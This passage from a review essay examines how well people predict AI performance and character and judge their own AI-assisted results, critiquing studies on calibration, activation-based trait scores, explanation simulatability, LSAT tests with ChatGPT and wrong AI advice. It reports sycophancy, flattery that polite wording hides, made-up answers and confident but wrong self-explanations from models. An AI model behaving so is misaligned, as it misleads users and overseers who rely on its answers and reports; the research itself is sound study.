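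To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, covering subjects such as law, mathematics and logic puzzles. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. They left it unchanged for most pairs of questions drawn at random. People should learn little about a model's arithmetic, for instance, from its answer to a question about a television sitcom. The researchers therefore used BERT, a small language model, to select pairs that were more likely to change people's minds.

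BERT predicted which pairs of questions would change a belief with an AUC of 0.81. A baseline that used only whether the first answer was right reached 0.60, so people's inferences follow a pattern that depends on the content of the questions. BERT also estimated that a wrong answer was more likely to change a belief than a right one (a probability of 0.46 against 0.32). Errors also had more influence than successes with conventional aids.

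The inferences could be badly wrong. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly answered a question about savings and consumption, which made people more confident that it could do a basic sum, but it got the sum wrong. It also kept track of three footballers as they swapped positions, but failed on a problem with almost the same wording.

### Does a better model do worse in use?

Vafa and colleagues also compared eight models by how well people's beliefs matched their answers. For each pair of questions, with *y* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

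y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

A model scores well if people believe its right answers and doubt its wrong ones. The weight α is how much a wrong answer matters. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when their belief *b* that it is right reaches α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The researchers then divide the total by the highest score the model could have reached.

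At the 50% threshold, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score, 0.569. At the 99% threshold, it had the worst score, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392. The researchers conclude that more capable models can do worse where mistakes are serious, because their right answers make people overconfident in them.

The mechanism is plausible, but these numbers are weak evidence that a careful user should prefer Alpaca. At the 99% threshold, the score almost entirely measures how much people doubted, on average, that the model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. It implies that they would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly and Alpaca about 61%. The score is also divided by its highest possible value, so making fewer mistakes doesn't raise it. With beliefs around these levels, a user who insisted on 99%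 confidence would seldom use either model. The beliefs in this comparison were also BERT's estimates of what people would think after seeing a single answer.

All eight models are now old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on such questions. This makes it easier to forecast how often a model will be right, since "nearly always" is close to the truth, but not which answers will be wrong. People may also see fewer errors to learn from.

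Other research suggests why people would make the calculus mistake. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people overestimated AI systems relative to themselves. They also expected a system's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Someone who thinks a model has one general level of ability will raise or lower all their forecasts together, and will be slow to learn that it is good at one task and poor at a closely related one.

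Researchers call this unevenness the "jagged frontier" of AI ability. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found no significant difference between how much mistakes on easy tasks and mistakes on hard tasks put people off, although easy-task mistakes might be expected to do so more because they are less like human mistakes. In an exploratory analysis, task difficulty mattered mainly to participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI. Perhaps people who regularly follow AI have learned to expect odd failures. That would be a change since the earlier studies, though an exploratory result can only suggest it.

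### Belief in the answer on the screen

Once users have seen an answer, they can judge it by how it sounds as well as by the question and their experience, which are all they have to go by beforehand. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether this helps in experiments with 301 participants (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024).

A language model computes a probability for each possible continuation of a text. The researchers used these probabilities to measure the model's confidence in its answers. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability of the letter the model chose. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability of the reply "true". Participants did not see these probabilities. They read the question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated how likely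 the answer was to be correct.

Steyvers and colleagues found that participants who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right (the "calibration gap"). The models' own probabilities were also a better guide to which answers were right than participants' judgments were (the "discrimination gap"). Longer explanations made participants more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

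The size of the overestimate depends on the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants who had learned from ordinary use to expect better would have overestimated them for that reason alone. The choice of questions cannot explain the discrimination gap, however, because that gap concerns how well participants could tell right answers from wrong ones, not how accurate they thought the models were overall.

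In a second experiment, the explanations opened with wording that expressed low, medium or high certainty. When this wording matched the model's computed confidence, both gaps narrowed. People could therefore use information from the models' probabilities that the usual explanations left out, once the wording conveyed it.

This remedy is limited by how accurate the model's confidence is. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that current models are themselves overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A user who adopted such a model's confidence would still check too little on hard tasks, where checking is most useful.

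### Forecasts of a chatbot's character

Some forecasts are about a model's character rather than whether its answers will be right. People who set up a chatbot as a companion or tutor want to know whether it will be kind, honest or inclined to flatter. They usually configure it with a system prompt, a standing instruction given to the model before the conversation starts, and have to guess how the chatbot will behave as a result.

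Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 people to write a system prompt for a chatbot that would give emotional support. Before talking to it, participants rated how strongly it would show each of eight traits, on scales that ran from one extreme to its opposite, such as sycophantic to honest. The researchers compared these forecasts with a measurement of the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes text. They obtained the measurement as follows:

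1. For each trait, a language model wrote pairs of opposite instructions, such as to respond with compassion or with detachment, and 40 situations that called for a response.
2. The chatbot's model, Llama-3.2-3B, responded to every situation under every instruction. Another language model checked the responses, and the researchers kept those that showed the intended trait.
3. The researchers averaged the activations for the compassionate responses, did the same for the detached ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, **b**, is a direction in the space of possible activations.
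4. They then took the activations **a** at the end of a participant's system prompt and calculated how far these pointed in that direction: score = (**a** · **b**) / ‖**b**‖.
5. They rescaled the scores so that prompts designed to be as extreme as possible marked the ends of the scale.

The "actual" trait in this study is therefore a reading taken before the chatbot has written a word to the participant.

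Participants had some idea of what their prompts would do. Their forecasts correlated with the scores on every trait the researchers could analyse (0.68 for empathy). But they misjudged the level of 11 out of 15 traits. They expected the chatbot to be 0.7 to 1.2 standard deviations more empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest than the scores indicated, and 0.4 standard deviations less sycophantic.

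Karny and colleagues see an optimism bias here, and the direction of these errors fits. But the evidence is weaker than 11 out of 15 suggests, because the traits come in opposite pairs. Someone who expects too much honesty will tend to expect too little sycophancy, so these are hardly two separate findings. Participants also expected slightly too little respectfulness, which optimism would not explain, and they were about right on average about discouragement and made-up information. Their largest error by far was underestimating how serious the chatbot would be (by 1.8 standard deviations), which has little to do with optimism.

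Another study gives some support to the finding that people underestimate sycophancy. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) found that people expect more objective and informative replies from an AI than from another person asked the same question. They also prompted language models to describe what a user probably wanted. For questions about personal conflicts and requests for advice, the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions was "seeking validation". People who ask for an assessment will get more flattery than they expected if the model's training leads it to offer reassurance.

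Half of the participants in Karny and colleagues' experiment saw a chart of the trait scores before they started chatting. They trusted the chatbot more afterwards than the other half did (5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale), but they did not revise their prompts more often or feel better able to predict unintended behaviour. Participants made all their trait forecasts before the chart appeared, so the experiment could not show whether the chart made forecasts more accurate.

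### Forecasts over a whole conversation

The same team tested this in a larger experiment. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), 246 people read a system prompt, forecast six traits, chatted with the model for ten minutes and then rated the same traits again. One prompt described a helpful assistant and the other a bold character willing to play any role. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, and the researchers measured its activations after each user message, just before the reply.

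They measured error as a root mean squared error (RMSE) over the six traits, with both ratings and scores on a scale from −1 to +1:

RMSE = √( (1/6) × Σ (rating − score)² )

Squaring gives large misses extra weight. In the first session, when nobody saw any scores, the error was about 0.6 to 0.7. With an error that size, someone equally wrong about every trait would miss each one by about a third of the scale.

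Talking to the chatbot did not help people judge it more accurately. Their average error was 0.57 for the assistant and 0.63 for the role-playing character before the conversation, and 0.64 and 0.69 afterwards, measured against the average score over the conversation. The role-playing character was harder to judge both times, and in simulated conversations its scores also varied a little more from message to message.

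In the second session, one group again saw no scores, a second saw a chart based on the system prompt alone, and a third saw a chart that changed with every message. In their final ratings, the groups with a chart made errors 0.36 standard deviations smaller than the group without one. Errors were 0.32 standard deviations smaller with the changing chart than with the fixed one, and most of that benefit came with the role-playing character. People who never saw a chart became more confident over the study that they could predict the model, although their ratings of the chatbot became no more accurate. People who saw a chart did not become more confident.

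### Are activations a fair stand-in for behaviour?

These results show that people are poor at predicting activation scores. Whether they are also poor at predicting the chatbot's behavior depends on how closely the scores correspond to that behavior.

There are good reasons to take the scores seriously. Researchers have changed models' behaviour using some directions of this kind, so the activations are more than a by-product. In the later experiment, the scores very closely followed the strength of the trait requested in the system prompt, with an R² of at least 0.90 for all six traits. In the first experiment, R² ranged from 0.34 for made-up information to 0.90. Activations might also reveal a tendency that polite wording conceals. Karny and colleagues give the example of a model that favours agreeing with the user over being accurate, though the reply doesn't show it.

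The test with graded system prompts shows that the scores reflect what a prompt asks for, but not that they match how people would describe the replies in a real conversation. One participant in the later experiment asked the role-playing character for advice on making friends and getting work as an audiobook narrator. The participant ignored the chart, read the replies and described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic". But the empathy score was negative after every message and averaged −0.38. The researchers treat the description as a severe error by the participant, although they agree that the replies read as supportive.

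A chatbot's replies are the behaviour that matters to someone who wants to know how it will treat them. If the replies are kind and the score is negative, a more natural conclusion is that the score has measured something else, unless the model goes on to do something unkind. The subject of the conversation may partly explain the mismatch. Two other participants asked about retirement savings, among other things, while their chatbot's empathy score was clearly negative. A plain answer about savings shows little empathy, but few people would call it unempathetic.

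The sycophancy score may also be unreliable. In simulated conversations with the assistant, messages designed to elicit empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, but messages designed to elicit sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Perhaps the model did not become sycophantic, or perhaps it did and the score did not detect it. Independent readers could settle this by rating the replies. In the earlier experiment, short system prompts scored higher than longer ones with the same meaning, so a participant who wrote a long, warm prompt could appear to have overestimated the chatbot's warmth.

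This also affects how we should interpret the benefit of the charts, which was that people who saw the scores gave ratings closer to them. Karny and colleagues reply that participants could not just copy the answer, because they had to combine readings from a whole conversation. That describes the task fairly, but a chart of misleading numbers would also have moved people's ratings towards those numbers. A stricter test would be to ask people with and without the chart to predict the chatbot's next replies, and have independent readers judge who was right.

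Forecasts about agents, which act on a user's behalf, are easier to check, because an agent either opens a file or does not, and they can also matter more. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore. That list tells Git, a version-control program, which files to leave out of a project's history, and programmers often use it for files that contain passwords and keys. It does not by itself stop an agent from reading them, so the programmer may unknowingly send secrets to another company. The example is hypothetical, and they do not estimate how many people hold this belief. They warn that researchers use many methods to find out what people believe, including interviews, drawings and prediction tests, which makes the results hard to compare.

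### Do a model's explanations make it more predictable?

Unlike an autopilot, a language model can explain its answers in ordinary language. If an explanation gives the model's real reasons for a decision, readers should be able to predict its decision in a similar case. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as how well someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations.

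*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a common form of the test. A predictor *P* sees a question *x*, the model's answer *y* and a changed version of the question, *x*_cf, and predicts the model's answer to the changed version. The predictor then does this again with the model's explanation *e*:

without explanation: prediction = P(x, y, x_cf)

with explanation: prediction = P(x, y, e, x_cf)

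The difference in accuracy measures the value of the explanation. This standard is more demanding than asking whether people find an explanation clear or convincing.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested 28 people using explanations by GPT-4. Participants predicted the model's answers to yes-or-no questions that required some general knowledge, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. With the explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 and accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%.

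| How the second question differed from the first | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added supporting facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changed a quantity word, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| New question written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| New question written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
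| New question written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

Each row is based on 100 predictions, so the overall gain is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could well be due to chance. Participants also made each prediction without an explanation first, and a second look at a question may itself help a little. The rise in confidence is much harder to dismiss. Participants felt considerably more certain about what the model would say, though they predicted it hardly any better.

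The participants' written reasons show when an explanation helped. One explanation mentioned a programme that provides free or cheaper school lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant could apply the same criterion to the next question, about guaranteed lunches. An explanation was of little use if the second question changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned. Some explanations were misleading. After reading a persuasive comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly predicted that the model would call police work dangerous.

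A month later, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reported larger gains, but with other language models making the predictions instead of people. Explanations improved the accuracy of predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on which model wrote them. They corrected 11% to 36.5% of the predictions that had been wrong without them. On the same measure, the gain in Hong and Roth's human study is about 5%.

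Language models are a doubtful substitute for human readers in this test. Hong and Roth also used two models as predictors, and explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for the weaker model and about 15 for the stronger one. On questions that people had also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* adds that language models can bypass the explanation and predict the answer from prior knowledge of the task. A person without that knowledge would have to rely much more on the explanation.

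The gains also seem to depend on the type of task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts, where there may be no simple criterion to state. The predictors were five language models of very different strength, and explanations from the original models did not help them. The researchers then trained the original models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones less accurate than they were with the conversation alone. The trained models wrote confident, specific accounts of what would have changed their answers, and these were often wrong.

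## How accurately do people judge their own results when an aid helps them?

Someone who overrates an aid has reason to overrate the work it helped produce. *Trust in automation and meta-cognitive accuracy in NPP operating crews*, probably from 2006, looked for this link in simulator data from nuclear power plant (NPP) crews. The analysis came from the OECD Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway. "Metacognitive accuracy" here means how well operators judge their own performance during complex work. It matters for safety because a crew that wrongly believes it has an event under control has no reason to change what it is doing.

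The researchers distinguished rule-based scenarios, in which the crew recognises the situation and follows a set procedure, from knowledge-based scenarios, in which no procedure quite fits and the crew has to reason from its understanding of the plant. Trust in automation and metacognitive accuracy were highly correlated in the knowledge-based scenarios but not correlated in the rule-based ones. In the knowledge-based scenarios, operators with high trust overestimated their performance, those with low trust underestimated it, and those with moderate trust judged it realistically.

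The researchers suggest that trust affects how operators judge themselves. That is plausible, because a crew with a procedure can track its progress by ticking off the steps, while a crew without one has less to judge by and may be reassured by automation that seems to be working well. But the correlation would look the same if operators who believed they had done well gave the automation some of the credit. It could also arise because some people rate everything highly, including themselves and the automation. That habit should have produced a correlation in the rule-based scenarios too, so the contrast between the two kinds of scenario is evidence against this explanation, unless nearly everyone did well with a procedure and there was little variation to explain.

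Operators who trusted the automation could also have overestimated their performance either because they rated themselves higher, or because they performed worse but rated themselves the same as everyone else. The second explanation is plausible because Muir and Moray found that people monitor automation less when they trust it more. The first would call for better self-assessment, and the second for better monitoring.

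The result also doesn't show that medium trust is best. If researchers put self-ratings and expert scores on the same scale by setting both averages to zero, the average operator will seem to judge their performance accurately even if the group as a whole overrates itself. Simulator studies with professional crews tend to be small, and high correlations in small samples often shrink in later ones.

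The difference between the scenarios has some further support. *Metacognition in Nuclear Process Control* (Lau, Skraaning and Jamieson, 2009) found that operators in a full-scope control-room simulator were less realistic about their performance in knowledge-based scenarios than in procedure-guided ones, and less realistic when the workload felt extreme. Skraaning worked at Halden, so the two analyses may share data. *The Specificity of Metacognition in Nuclear Process Control* (Demas) compared recently retired operators' self-ratings with experts' ratings. The self-ratings varied appropriately with the difficulty of the scenario, and the operators could judge their overall performance separately from their awareness of the state of the plant. So experienced operators do have some insight into their own work, although they need little insight to notice that a hard scenario went worse than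 an easy one.

### Twenty logic questions with ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2025, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Each question appeared beside a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o, and a button copied the question for pasting into the chat. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message per question, then chose an answer and marked their confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain".

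Before and after the test, participants estimated three scores: their own with the chatbot, their own without it, and the chatbot's without them. The researchers measured the chatbot's actual score by running it 100 times. They took the unaided score from 3,543 people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues.

| Score out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual |
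|---|---|---|---|
| Participant with ChatGPT | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| Participant without ChatGPT | 11.64 | 11.61 | 9.45 (earlier sample) |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |

Participants overestimated their joint performance by 3.5 questions on average. Their average estimate was higher than the best score anyone achieved, which was 16. Estimates rose by half a question after participants worked through all twenty questions, so the experience did not make them more accurate.

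Participants also overestimated the chatbot's score, by about four questions. Their average estimate of 17.74 is probably a little too high, because the answers vary more than is possible for numbers between 0 and 20, so a few people must have entered impossible ones. But the overestimate is real, because the two quarters of the sample with a normal spread of answers gave averages of 17.68 and 18.0. Participants in the same experiment thus overestimated both their own scores and the chatbot's, by similar amounts. Perhaps they judged their own score mainly by how good they thought the chatbot was. That would have been reasonable for people who mostly passed on the chatbot's answers, and it would have worked if they had been right about the chatbot.

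Many participants mostly passed on the chatbot's answers. When asked how they had used it, 59% described relying on it heavily, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the reply. Another 22% said they had used it to check answers they had worked out themselves. Of the 11,944 messages participants sent, only 3,074 were more than a copy of the question. On average, participants scored slightly lower than the chatbot alone. Although 55% of them beat its average score, about half of the chatbot's own runs would probably do that too, so this is weak evidence that those participants improved on its answers.

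The table also shows uplift. Participants thought the chatbot had gained them 4.9 questions (16.50 − 11.61), while the comparison with the earlier sample puts the gain at 3.5 (12.98 − 9.45). The error in uplift, 1.4 questions, is much smaller than the error in joint performance because participants also overestimated what they could do alone, and the two errors partly cancel. Overestimating one's own ability can still matter when deciding whether to accept advice. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, cites a study of 249 people in which He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found that those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted.

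Participants also had trouble telling which of their answers were wrong. Their average confidence was 82.5 for right answers and 77.0 for wrong ones, and the mean AUC was 0.62, not far above the chance level of 0.5. With about 13 right answers and seven wrong ones, luck alone moves a person's AUC up or down by more than 0.1, and the AUCs in this sample varied no more than they would if everyone had the same weak but real ability. Fernandes and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that confidence was effectively random or worse for the 36 people whose AUC was no better than chance.

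GPT-4o, released in May 2024, got 68% of these questions right, and current models are far stronger. If a user passed on answers from a model that got all twenty right, an estimate of 16.5 would be 3.5 questions too low. The size and even the direction of the bias therefore depend on the aid and the test. The low sensitivity may persist with better aids, because errors do not become easier to spot as they become rarer.

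### Does the aid cause the overestimation?

The first experiment had no unaided group of its own, and people overestimate themselves without AI too. In a second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues therefore had 245 people take the test with ChatGPT and 207 take it alone. They also gave participants a reason to judge carefully by promising a bonus of 50 pence for an estimate close to the actual score. (In the end everyone received it.)

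| | With ChatGPT | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Own estimate | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Confidence in right answers | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 82.6 | 73.0 |
| Mean AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

On average, people who used ChatGPT overestimated their scores by about as much as people who did not. ChatGPT raised the average score by 3.6 questions and the average estimate by 3.5. The two groups were also about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

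The second experiment does not support the view, described in Koch's review, that the gap between performance and self-assessment widens when people use AI. In the first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues had found about twice as much bias with AI, but they were comparing their participants with Jansen's unaided sample. The unaided group in the second experiment was also far more biased than Jansen's, although both took the same test without help. Something else about the samples or the procedure must have caused that difference, and it could equally have caused the difference in the first experiment. Comparing randomly assigned groups within one experiment is much safer.

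People may overestimate their results by the same amount with and without an aid, but for different reasons. Those working alone may overrate their own reasoning, while those using a chatbot may overrate the chatbot. In earlier experiments that Fernandes and colleagues cite, people overestimated the benefit of even a sham AI that gave them no help. If the causes differ, better information about the aid would help only the people who use one.

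The bonus did not make people with ChatGPT more accurate at judging their own scores. They overestimated by 3.5 questions in the first experiment and 3.8 in the second. But 50 pence is a small reward for a test that took them almost an hour, and paying people to judge well can help only if they have some way to find out how they did.

### Knowing about AI

In both experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, participants who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores by more. The researchers measured AI literacy with a 31-statement questionnaire, in which participants rated their technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use of AI. They describe the result as a paradox, since people who know more about AI might be expected to judge their results with it more accurately.

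Technical understanding correlated only weakly with overestimation, at 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second, and so accounted for about 4% of the variation in it. Technical understanding had no clear relation to the actual scores. The other two parts of the questionnaire had weaker links to overestimation, and only the link with critical appraisal in the second experiment was statistically significant.

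A less paradoxical explanation is that participants rated their own literacy, and someone who rates their knowledge of AI generously will probably rate their test results generously too. The two ratings would then correlate whether or not these people knew anything about AI. The researchers acknowledge this problem with self-report. Generous rating is a weaker explanation for a result in the second experiment, where people who claimed more technical understanding were also slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (a correlation of −0.21 with AUC). In the first experiment this correlation was only −0.10, which could be chance. A factual test about language models would help separate participants' real knowledge from what they claimed to know.

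### The Dunning-Kruger effect and its critics

In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did badly on tests of reasoning, grammar and humour greatly overestimated how well they had done, while the best performers slightly underestimated themselves. They argued that this pattern, now called the Dunning-Kruger effect, arises because the skills needed to answer well are also needed to recognise a good answer. Many people have since assumed that chatbots would make the effect worse by giving novices polished answers they cannot judge.

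Critics, among them Gignac and Zajenkowski, have argued that the Dunning-Kruger effect may be largely a statistical artefact. Suppose, for example, that everyone in a group has the same skill, enough to answer 13 of 20 questions correctly on average, and everyone estimates their score at 15. Their actual scores range from 10 to 16 by luck. A researcher who sorts them by score will find that the lowest scorers overestimated by five and the highest underestimated by one. This looks like the Dunning-Kruger effect, even though nobody in the group has less insight than anyone else.

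Fernandes and colleagues reply that two teams, including Jansen's, have found the effect again in large samples. That rules out a fluke in the original data, but an artefact of this kind would also return in every new sample. To deal with the problem, the researchers used a statistical model that separates skill from luck. Each person has a skill *θ*, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability:

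score ~ Binomial(20, Φ(θ))

estimate ~ Binomial(20, Φ((θ + b) / σ))

In the first line, the score is the number of right answers to 20 questions, each with the probability Φ(θ) of being answered correctly. The second line models the person's estimate the same way, but uses a distorted version of their skill. The bias *b* shifts everyone's estimate up or down. When *σ*, which the researchers call metacognitive noise, is above 1, estimates move towards the middle and differ less from person to person than skills do. Fernandes and colleagues call the pattern a Dunning-Kruger effect only if *b* is above 0 and *σ* is above 1.

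For Jansen's unaided sample, the best estimates were *b* = 0.23 and *σ* = 1.78. For the people with ChatGPT in the first experiment, they were *b* = 0.45 and *σ* = 1.01. Putting these values into the formulas gives the typical estimate at three levels of skill:

| Expected right answers | Expected estimate, alone | Expected estimate, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| 10.0 | 11.0 | 13.4 |
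| 16.8 | 15.1 | 18.5 |

When people work without ChatGPT, weak performers overestimate their results and strong performers underestimate theirs. This pattern, known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, disappears when people use ChatGPT because everyone then overestimates. The researchers describe this as AI levelling people's ability to judge themselves.

Overestimation looks less uniform in the raw data. In the first experiment, the 110 lowest scorers overestimated by 4.5 questions and the 22 highest by 1.7. The lowest scorers in the second experiment also overestimated most. Fernandes and colleagues attribute this to the bias that everyone shares. The scale has a ceiling, so a person with 16 right answers cannot overestimate by more than four. Their reading is fair, but the effect is still present if it is defined simply as "the worst performers overestimate most".

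The second experiment's result is also less clear. *σ* was 1.13 with ChatGPT and 1.53 without, and the ranges of plausible values overlap (0.93 to 1.36 and 1.18 to 1.96). The effect was probably weaker with ChatGPT, but some of it may have remained.

The model does not settle the dispute with the critics either. It allows for luck in the scores, which was the problem in the made-up case, but it gives everyone in a group the same *σ*, so it cannot show whether the least skilled have less insight than the others, as Kruger and Dunning claimed. A value above 1 means only that people's estimates differ less than their skills. That would happen if everyone had a vague idea of their own level and guessed near the middle to be safe.

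"Skill" is also hard to interpret for someone using a chatbot, because *θ* in the ChatGPT group describes the joint performance of person and model. More than half of the participants in the first experiment scored 14, 15 or 16, close to the chatbot's own average. A low scorer might be a poor reasoner, or a good one who overruled the chatbot at the wrong moments. Fernandes and colleagues did not measure how well these participants reasoned alone, so the experiments don't show whether poor reasoners are especially overconfident when they have help. The researchers suggest that AI may have made participants equally skilled and equally unaware, which fits the data better than the claim that AI cures the Dunning-Kruger effect.

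### When all the advice is wrong

ChatGPT improved people's scores in these experiments, so the rise in their estimates was justified. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether estimates also rise when the aid makes people's answers worse. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Few texts mention such details, so language models tend to make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got these questions wrong.

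Half of the participants answered without AI. The others could ask for the model's answer to each question or, in the last experiment, saw it automatically. Everyone could decline to answer. The researchers counted blanks, random typing and explicit admissions of ignorance as "I don't know", but counted a hesitant guess as an answer. In the first experiment, the model generated its answers live and failed to respond to about one request in ten. In later experiments, participants saw wrong answers that the researchers had recorded beforehand.

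In Studies 2 to 4, some participants also had money at stake. They gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined.

| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a, live model | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b, recorded answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
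| Study 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, automatic advice | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI, people almost stopped saying that they did not know. When no money was at stake, the share of correct answers across Studies 2 to 4 fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. People with AI gave more answers but got fewer right, so the advice did more than replace "I don't know" with wrong answers. Some people must also have given up a right answer that they knew or would have guessed.

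Only Study 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI and without money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 and 28% of answers were correct. With AI, confidence rose to 75.9 while accuracy fell to 10%. If the scale is read as a percentage, people as a group were overconfident by about two points without AI and 66 points with it. In the LSAT experiments, people overestimated their performance by about the same amount with and without the aid, whereas here the aid created nearly all of the overestimation.

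Putting money at stake helped a little. Participants who could lose money asked for advice less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in Study 2) and, when they had AI, got more answers right. In Study 3, where every question came with a reminder of the payment rule, they also said "I don't know" more often. But they still answered far too many questions. At the rates in Study 3, a person would lose about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about three cents without it.

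Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. Their data also fit a simpler account in which the threshold doesn't change. Under the payment rule, answering pays off whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 on average, so by their own estimate they were right to answer. On this account, their mistake would be expecting the advice to be correct, and they would say "I don't know" less often as a result. The researchers leave open whether trust, a lower perceived cost of answering or the fluency of the text is responsible. A study could test whether the threshold changes by comparing equally confident people with and without AI to see whether those with AI still decline less often.

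Because all the advice was wrong, people cannot have admitted ignorance less often because the aid had taught them something. With an aid that is usually right, following the advice is sensible, and fewer admissions of ignorance may mean that people know more. When an aid is wrong and its users have little independent knowledge, most of them do not notice the error, and they feel surer than they would have felt alone.

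Because the researchers picked questions the model would fail, the experiments can't show whether AI makes people more or less accurate overall. Participants did not know how the questions had been picked, and their confidence may have come from long experience with models that are usually right. A better model would also have helped them more on these questions. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

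A rough calculation shows how much depends on the share of wrong advice. Assume that people accept right advice nine times out of ten, and that with wrong advice they still find the correct answer 9.2% of the time. If the model is right on a share *p* of the questions, then

accuracy with AI = 0.9 × p + 0.092 × (1 − p)

When *p* is about 0.23, this equals the 27.5% accuracy that people reached alone. A model that got one in four of these obscure questions right would therefore make its users slightly more accurate. For users' accuracy to match their confidence of 76%, the model would have to be right about 83% of the time. Many people use chatbots for questions on which the models do at least that well, and there the same confidence would be justified or even too low. The experiments cannot show whether people would be more cautious on the 17% of questions the model got wrong. Testing this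 would require a mixture of right and wrong advice, with a confidence rating for each answer.

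## How accurately do people judge how much time and effort an aid saves?

To judge how much time an aid saved, people have to guess how long the work would have taken without it. Suppose a programmer finishes a job in an hour with an AI tool. The tool cut her time by 20% if she would have needed 75 minutes alone, but it made the job take 20% longer if she would have needed only 50. She can't find out by repeating the job without the tool, because she would already know the solution.

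Researchers avoid the problem by randomly choosing which of many tasks people do with the aid and which they do without it. The two sets of tasks should be about equally hard, so the difference in average time is the effect of the aid. This method can show whether people's estimates of the time saved are biased on average, but not how much time the aid saves on any single task.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

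Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report an experiment of this kind by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The participants were 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had contributed to their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. The experiment had five steps:

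1. Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix, that should take no more than about two hours each.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on the task. If so, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
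4. The developer did the task, usually while recording the screen, and reported how long it took, including any changes that reviewers asked for.
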